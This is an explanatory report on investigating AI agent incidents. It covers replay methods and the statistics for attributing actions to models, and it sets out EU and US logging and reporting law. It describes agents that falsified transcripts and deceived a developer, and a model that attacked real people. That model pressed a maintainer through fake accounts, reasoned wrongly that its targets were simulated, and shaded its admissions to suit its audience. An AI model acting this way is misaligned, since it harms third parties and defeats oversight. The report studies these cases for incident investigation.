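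Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

### Which models took part

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also attributes the incident mainly to the internal model, which it describes as comparable in scale to Sol. Wijk and colleagues could not exclude a small contribution from other models, since OpenAI had run the tasks with several. But all the transcripts came from the two named models, and the tracing test matched 99 of the 100 sampled messages to agents in the transcripts. Even allowing for sampling error, a third model probably wrote no more than about 5% of the messages.

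Sol's share depends on what an investigator counts. It accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. The attribution also depends on OpenAI's own labels, because the investigators had no direct access to its systems and worked from the data it supplied. There is no obvious reason to doubt the labels here, but an investigator of a routed run would have to trust every provider's labels in the same way.

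Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would at least have had no part in the attack, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

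The investigators could not run the internal model themselves, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators could establish what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but could not test what the main model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

### Investigating from outside

Investigators without inside access have to start from the traces that agents leave on public websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five such reports, which the nonprofit research group published between 23 September and 14 October 2026. Two are marked "Model and operator unknown".

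In one of those two reports, Transluce found two sets of activity in which agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce could tell that the agents were trying to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, but not which model they ran on or who had started them. The other report describes what may be searches for historical newspapers in five archives.

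According to a third report, MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs, but nobody has established that any attempt succeeded. Outside investigators can sometimes identify a model, but they usually see only what reached someone else's server. Without the requests, the history or the reasoning, they can't replay the run or check whether a fallback model took over partway through.

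### How a replay works

A transcript records one of many runs that could have happened. To find out how typical it was, an investigator can replay it from a chosen point:

1. Pick a point shortly before the action in question.
2. Restore what the model had received by then, including the instructions, history, tool definitions and settings.
3. Have the model continue many times, and count how often it takes the same action.
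4. Change one thing, such as a sentence in the history or the model itself, and sample again.
5. Compare the two rates.

A replay can stop after the next action or continue for several more. Longer replays need tool results, and the investigator usually can't give the model access to the real systems again. In a September 2026 assessment of four incidents involving its models, Anthropic had another Claude model invent plausible tool results. A language model then judged whether each continuation contained the harmful action.

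In the invented run, the company wants to know why call 5 named the live database as the unused one. Model B answered that call, and the harness or the router may have shortened the history so that the subagent's finding dropped out. Suppose the company replays the call in four versions and gets these rates of naming the wrong database:

| | Subagent's finding in the history | Finding removed |
|---|---|---|
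| **Model A** | 1% | 48% |
| **Model B** | 30% | 50% |

Switching from A to B makes the mistake 30 times as likely when the history includes the finding. Without the finding, the switch hardly matters, because both models are more or less guessing between two databases. If the saved request shows that B received the finding, the company should take B off its fallback list. If the finding was missing, the company should change how its software shortens the history, since replacing B would help very little. Changing the model and the history together would have given rates of 1% and 50%, with no way to tell which change caused the increase.

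### How many replays are enough

Investigators may be tempted to dismiss an action as a fluke if it doesn't recur in a few attempts. If the true rate is p and the replays are independent, the probability that the action never appears in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For 20 replays,

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

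An action that never recurs in 20 replays could still happen in up to about 14% of runs. An agent that deleted the wrong database in one run out of seven would be unusable. To bring that limit below 1%, the investigator needs 299 replays without a recurrence.

Three recurrences in 20 replays give an estimated rate of 15%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Comparing two versions takes fewer replays when the difference between them is large. A drop from 83% to 13% would be clear with 20 replays of each version, but a change from 2% to 5% could well be chance even with 200 of each.

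More replays from the same point make the estimated rate for that point more precise, but they don't show how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic notes that for some of its own results, extra samples from the same actions would have added little because samples from one point resemble one another. To learn how a model behaves in general, an investigator needs replays from many points in many transcripts.

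### Attributing a call with replay rates

Replay rates can also help when the log doesn't show which model answered a call. Suppose the company knows from the router's statistics that Model B answers 10% of its calls and Model A the rest. Replays show that B makes a certain mistake in 30% of cases and A in 1%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that B answered a call containing that mistake is

P(B | mistake) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.039 ≈ 77%

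Among 1,000 such calls, B would make 30 mistakes and A would make nine. Observing the mistake raises the probability that B was responsible from 10% to 77%, but A still makes nearly one in four of these mistakes. That may be enough to decide which model to examine first, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer or a court that B deleted the database.

The result also depends heavily on rates that the company may not know well:

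| What changes | Probability that B answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% |
| B answers only 1% of calls | 23% |
| The subagent's finding was missing, so the rates are 50% and 48% | 10% |
| A's true rate is 14%, the limit after 20 replays without a mistake | 19% |
| The grader also flags 5% of harmless continuations, and nobody corrects for this | 38% |

In the third case, the mistake provides almost no information about which model made it, because both models make it equally often. The fourth case shows the danger of small samples. An investigator who replayed A 20 times and saw no mistake might assume that A never makes it and that B was certainly responsible, although the data would still be compatible with a probability of only 19% that B was responsible.

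B's 10% share of all calls may also be the wrong starting point, because fallbacks are more common when servers are overloaded or a classifier blocks dangerous material. B's share of the calls at that hour, or of calls about deleting data, could be much higher.

### The UK AISI incident

In another July 2026 incident, investigators could still run the model. In a test, UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and no harm resulted.

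According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Unlike a single transcript, these runs already allow an estimate of how often the model goes wrong when it starts from scratch. The estimate is 21%, and the true rate is probably between 11% and 35%.

UK AISI and Anthropic each investigated the incident and published their findings on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments, which used simulated copies of the original test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, like the one a harness writes when it shortens a long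 history. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing the attack would be harmful. In other versions, they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

The edits did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 attacked in almost every run, often in situations where it had told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the people were part of the simulation. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. Random errors should go both ways, so UK AISI sees this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it carry on.

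Anthropic replayed the original transcript and got a more mixed result. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives these rates:

| Point in the transcript | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Unchanged | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Model's notes edited to warn of harm to real people | Started it in 13% |
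| During the attack | Unchanged | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| During the attack | Explicit evidence added that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

The 83% applies only to replays that Anthropic started from a point where Mythos 5 had already failed with the intended methods and found the project. Most of the 43 original runs either never reached such a point or went another way, so reporting 83% as the chance of an attack in a new run would exaggerate the danger about fourfold. The general rate of 21%, however, understates how likely the attack had become by that point.

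The two investigations seem to conflict on whether warnings work. UK AISI found no effect from telling the model that its target was real, while Anthropic's warning cut the rate by 70 percentage points. Timing may explain some of the difference, because UK AISI's summary described actions the model had already taken, and Anthropic found that warnings had little effect once an attack was under way. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model's own progress notes led it to treat its plan as sound. The wording also differed, as UK AISI's edit stated a fact about the target and Anthropic's put a warning about harm into the model's own notes. Replaying both edits from the same point would show which difference matters.

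Anthropic also gave the same decision point to three other models, which started the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. If the model's name were missing from the log, and an investigator considered Mythos 5 and the model with the 13% rate equally likely to have answered, the attack would raise the probability that Mythos 5 had answered to 83 / (83 + 13), or about 86%.

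Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from several developers, though they were particularly marked in Mythos 5. In separate simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Anthropic's replays of earlier incidents

Anthropic's September assessment shows how replays can overturn an account based on transcripts alone. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration let Claude models reach real systems, although their instructions said they had no internet access. In July Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs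 on their own statements.

The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic replayed the run from several points with different edits:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Signs in the tool output that the target was real | The model said more often that it might be real (88% of replays, up from about 11%), but still took the harmful course in about 45% |
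| An explicit line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0%; in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated alternative |
| A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | The model stopped at once in 90% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence against the belief should have made the attack less common. In the first row, the stated belief changed but the behaviour didn't. Anthropic also showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised only 1% as real during the incident. So the model could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't while pursuing its plan.

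The last two rows show an effect that someone reading the transcript would probably miss. A few turns of the model's own activity can weaken an instruction, even if it is still in the history and the model obeyed it a moment earlier. An operator who finds the correct instruction in the log therefore can't assume that it was still having much effect.

Replays also changed the assessment of an internal research model that, in another of the incidents, broke into outside accounts, realised they were real and stopped. The model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays, so the original run may simply have been lucky, although the transcript alone suggests that the model corrects itself. Investigators rarely replay runs that ended well, so they could easily overestimate a model's caution.

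The cause was different again for Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly identified its target as a real company but acted on the assumption that the test allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it became significantly less common. Clearer rules about permitted targets might therefore have prevented this incident, but the Mythos 5 results suggest that rules given early in a long run would be less reliable.

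### When replays mislead

Sometimes investigators can't replay a run because the model is no longer available. This was the main obstacle in the Hugging Face investigation, and nostalgebraist faced a similar one because the suspected host had stopped offering DeepSeek R1. Access can also end suddenly. Kumari reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic later restored it only to a limited group of approved organisations. A company that had used Mythos 5 before the suspension could have had complete logs but no model to replay them on. A successor with a similar name is a poor substitute. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1.

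The model may also be available but run under different settings, because the operator often can't fully restore the original call's serving configuration. Safety classifiers can also change which model responds. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If a customer replayed one of those transcripts on Fable 5 with the fallback on, Opus 4.8 would probably write the continuations, so the customer would be measuring the wrong model. The investigator has to check which model was served for every replay.

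Tools also make replays difficult. In the invented run, the agent deleted clients_1, so nobody can replay call 5 against the original database. The company could restore a backup, but the sizes, connections and timestamps would differ from those in the original run. Invented tool results avoid this problem but may contain details that no real system would return. Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The problem is smaller when the replay covers only the next action, because the model then receives only tool results from the log, but the investigator can't see whether the model would have identified its mistake two steps later.

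The history can bias a replay. If the transcript already contains ten harmful steps, a model that continues it may be following that pattern. Swapping models calls for caution for the same reason. When Anthropic gave the three other models the Mythos 5 transcript, they had to continue from a situation they might never have got into themselves.

Replays are hardest to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. They will understate the rate of harmful actions if that suspicion makes the model behave better, and overstate it if the model takes more risks because it believes nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in its simulated version of the incident, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these results mean for real systems.

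Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI draw a different lesson. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real. Their argument is strong because Mythos 5 also called real people simulated in the original incident, so such a statement can't show that the model would have held back from a real target. The rates may not carry over to real cases, though. If the model acts badly in 30% of replays, that is good evidence that it sometimes acts this way, but weaker evidence that it would do so in 30% of real cases.

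### What replays can show about causes

Despite these problems, comparing two versions of a replay can be informative. If the invented tool results or the model's suspicions affect both versions equally, they distort each rate more than the difference between them. The same applies to errors by the grader, which is why Anthropic has the most confidence in its comparisons. An edit that cut the attack rate from 83% to 13% almost certainly affected the model's choice, even if neither figure is exactly right.

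Anthropic nevertheless trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Its own results cast doubt on this ranking. Admissions of possible harm appeared in 13% of Mythos 5's answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, the model retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Replays have weaknesses too, but they test what the model does, while answers that change with the audience are weak evidence of why it acted.

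A replay can identify the immediate causes of an action, such as a missing warning, a misleading note or a switch to another model. It can't show why the model responds to them as it does, which depends on its training. METR had earlier outlined a possible independent investigation of agents' tendencies after such an incident. Wijk and colleagues say their agreement with OpenAI left out three of its topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also redacted some context on how it had trained and used the internal model.

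Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause. Examples appeared during training but did not become more frequent, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. Adding more alignment exercises to the training made the behaviour less common, which suggests a possible remedy even though the cause is unknown.

The wider pattern is easier to study, but only with access to a developer's records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that group. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently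 for an initial eight weeks. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

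## What the law requires to be logged and reported

None of the main AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois expressly requires an operator to record which model answered each call. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and lets the companies concerned decide most of what those logs contain. The three state laws apply to developers of the most powerful models. The company in the invented run used an agent to tidy its own databases, so probably none of the four laws applies to it.

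### Logs under the EU AI Act

The Act's logging rules bind a system's maker and its deployer. The maker, which the Act calls the "provider" even if it runs no servers, develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. An operator that builds an agent for its own use is both maker and deployer.

High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and those built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Neither list includes deleting a spare database. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties. An operator that starts using a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants could take on those duties.

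The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the maker to monitor the system after its sale
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

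The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the model or its version.

Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, unless other laws set a different period. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the maker must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives after a year may therefore find the documentation of the system's design but no logs of what the system did.

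None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Cooley gives the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

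A system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether adding a fallback model would count as a significant change.

### Testing Article 12 on the six calls

Suppose a lender uses the invented run's harness, router and fallback to assess a loan application, which is a high-risk use. In call 5 Model B misreads the applicant's income, and in call 6 Model A rejects the application. The lender's log records when the application arrived, which data the agent consulted and what it decided, but not which model and provider answered each call, or with what settings.

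The lender could argue that this log complies. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and doesn't mention model calls. Mahale reports that the words "agent" and "orchestration" don't appear in the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems. In his reading, a company can log enough for all three purposes and still be unable to tell which model step or tool call determined a decision.

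A regulator could still infer from the purposes of logging a duty to record which model answered. If Model B makes far more mistakes than Model A, the lender can't monitor the system properly without knowing which one answered. That argument seems reasonable, but the lender could reply that it monitors the whole system's accuracy.

The reference to substantial modifications supports another argument for recording a model switch. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If the router switched to a model nobody had assessed, a regulator could argue that the log should have shown it. Oddly, this argument would not apply if the lender had declared Model B as a fallback from the start, because the switch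 would then have been planned.

Some compliance guides include more than the Act requires. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists model versions under record-keeping, but it cites Article 18, which concerns documentation. A list of versions also doesn't show which version handled a particular call. In practice, logs may already contain more than the legal minimum, since *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes model versions, tool calls and errors as typical log contents.

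Even a lender that wants to record everything does not control all the records. In the invented run, only the router's log showed why call 5 went to Model B. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not require a router or provider to keep its log if it neither makes nor deploys the lending system. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem for agents in general, where no single log contains a complete decision.

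### Who has to report an incident

The main reporting duties have different triggers and deadlines:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
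| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The maker must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It therefore can't wait to report until it knows which model made the mistake, but it may submit an incomplete report first.

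The maker must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In the lending example, the lender would have to be careful about changing its fallback list while testing what went wrong. But Article 73 doesn't stop the router from changing its own defaults, or Model B's developer from replacing the version behind the name. It also doesn't specify which records the investigation must use, so the lender could comply without having stored which model and provider served each call, or with what settings.

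Lawyers may disagree about whether Article 73 has any effect yet. Mahale writes that it has applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a part of the Act that the amendment did not change. However, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply. Mahale's view is consistent with the literal text, but the duty will be hard to enforce while the classification rules it depends on do not yet apply.

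### Incident duties for developers of general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", whatever the models are used for. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Cooley notes that the amendment left these duties in place. They have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

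If Models A and B were both above the threshold, their developers might have to report a serious incident involving the invented agent. But they would first have to hear about it, and Article 55 doesn't require them to collect records of calls made on other companies' servers.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers comes closer to what an auditor needs. Signatories agree that their incident reports will include the model involved, the chain of events, and the inputs and outputs that contributed. But if the operator had recorded only which model was requested, the report on the invented run would probably list Model A and omit Model B.

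### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operator, router or hosting company that has done neither has no duties under it.

The law also limits reportable incidents to four kinds. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit such deception. The loss of one company's customer database would not qualify,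 even if the law covered Model A's developer.

The state's form for reporting a qualifying incident must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form does not have to cover the served model, provider or settings of each call. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of certain safety documents for five years, but it sets no retention period for agent logs.

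New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Act's 72-hour reporting deadline gives the state an early warning, but reports filed that quickly are bound to contain mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the outside researchers' account was still changing in the third week.

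Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor could reasonably ask such a developer how it records fallbacks between its own models. The answer would be useful for a service like Claude Code, where one company controls the harness and the model, but it wouldn't provide a record of a run that an ordinary company sent through a router.

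China's guidance addresses operators more directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a national framework under which operators should keep logs of system and user activity in large-model services. It also cites advice from China's cybersecurity response centre that open-source agents should have a complete mechanism for auditing logs. A log of "system activity" could include the served model, but the quoted wording doesn't require it.

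### Technical standards for AI logs

Standards could supply much of the detail missing from Article 12, and two are nearly finished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 is an international specification for AI logs, and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements, though companies can still comply in other ways.

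According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists prEN 18229-1 as awaiting approval in late September. The European standards body CEN plans to publish that standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

CEN's draft *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lets companies choose which events to log according to risk. The system must make connections between log entries traceable only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The draft recommends timestamps but does not require them.

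*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists what the draft requires in logs, including failed operations, retries, fallback mechanisms and component identifiers. It doesn't list the served model for each call, and the draft sets no fixed format. Based on this description, a compliant log of the invented run should show the timeout in call 4 and the switch to Model B in call 5, provided the logging software could detect them. But a router can also move a call to another host to save money, without any error, and the log would show that move only if the company treated each host or model as a separate component.

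CEN's draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, contains the best argument for recording model identity. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs whether the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". An authority could hardly check this for the lending agent without knowing which models had answered. However, the definition appears in a note, and a company might satisfy it by showing that every model on its fallback list was part of the approved version. If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the company to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could be much longer than six months.

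Mahale criticises how the Commission requested these standards. The request's only passage on logging is 32 words long and requires the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. The Act leaves the details to the standards, but the request refers back to the Act. If the final standards require logs to identify the model, the committees will have chosen to add that requirement.

Other documents have similar gaps. Zhao examined a September 2026 internet draft on agent authorisation and found that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. In the invented run, those fields would show that the agent had asked to delete a database, but not which one. The OWASP standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) does call for logging the parameters of security-critical actions, along with the approver, time and outcome.

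### Should investigators have a right to the records?

Once the postponed rules apply, Article 21 will require the maker of a high-risk system to give EU authorities access to its automatic logs on a reasoned request, if the maker controls them. Article 74 will allow access to source code only after the authorities have exhausted the data and documentation. Mahale observes that the authorities will be reading records whose level of detail the company chose.

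The amendment also makes the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems whose maker developed the underlying model. One regulator could then trace a call from the harness to the model, but a run routed across several companies has no such single supervisor.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but gives outside investigators no right to read their logs. This became a public dispute after the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI set the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said in an interview quoted in The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary and should be mandatory. It is voluntary under federal law, but SB 53 might already have required a report if the agents' deception of OpenAI showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Subramanyam co-sponsors the federal FRONTIER Act and has asked to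 co-sponsor another bill that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

The case for compulsory access is that a company under investigation shouldn't decide which questions investigators may ask. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, argues that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

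One objection to giving investigators transcripts and prompts is that they can reveal trade secrets about how a developer trains and runs its models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, replies that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison shows that secrecy and inspection can coexist, and the EU's AI Act already requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. The comparison doesn't settle how much an investigator may publish.

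Security is a better reason to restrict access, because logs of a cyberattack can contain working exploits, passwords and customers' data, and each extra copy adds risk. But security mainly justifies limits on how investigators get access. OpenAI let the researchers read the transcripts only in its offices, and a law could impose the same condition without letting the company choose the period under review.

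OpenAI defends voluntary cooperation, saying it invited the researchers in, supported publication of their report and set an important precedent. Compelling access could make companies more guarded and lead them to write down less, and METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. That dependence is also a reason for a legal right of access, since an investigator who needs another invitation may hesitate to criticise the company. A right of access would work best alongside a duty to keep specific records, because a legal demand alone would not have produced the action times missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

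### Dividing responsibility by contract

An operator outside these laws has to rely on contracts to get its records. In the invented run, the company has a contract with the router, and the router has contracts with providers P, Q and R. The company may have no contract with R, in which case it has no contractual right to demand R's log of call 5. It could avoid this by using its own account with each provider, if the router allows it.

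For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the maker and the suppliers of its tools, components and services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. If a regulator concluded that a lender had to record which model was served, the lender would need terms that obliged its router to disclose this. The article doesn't list the fields to log, and it has been postponed with the other duties.

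Useful terms for the invented run would have included:

| Duty | Who takes it on | What it would have preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Save complete requests, responses and tool calls | Operator | The note naming clients_1 and the command to delete it |
| Return the served model and provider with each response | Router | Model B at R for call 5 |
| Keep every attempt and the reason for each switch | Router | The timeout at P and the rate limit at Q |
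| Keep the settings and software version used for each call | Provider | Any difference between P's and Q's versions of Model A |
| Stop routine deletion after notice of an incident | Router and provider | Records that would otherwise expire during the investigation |

A small operator probably can't negotiate most of this and will have to choose among standard terms. Terms that protect privacy can also make auditing harder. If an operator asks a provider to delete all prompts and responses immediately, it can no longer check its own copy against the provider's. The provider could still keep the model name, the settings and a hash of the text.

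Zhao recommends that buyers ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. He cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, but a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

He also recommends settling the exact claim, the records and the test before anyone reads the logs. The company might claim that in March only Model A answered calls in runs that could delete data. A single authentic router entry for Model B in such a run would disprove the claim, even if half the other records were missing. To confirm it, the company would need a trustworthy record of the served model for every call in those runs, including calls by subagents.
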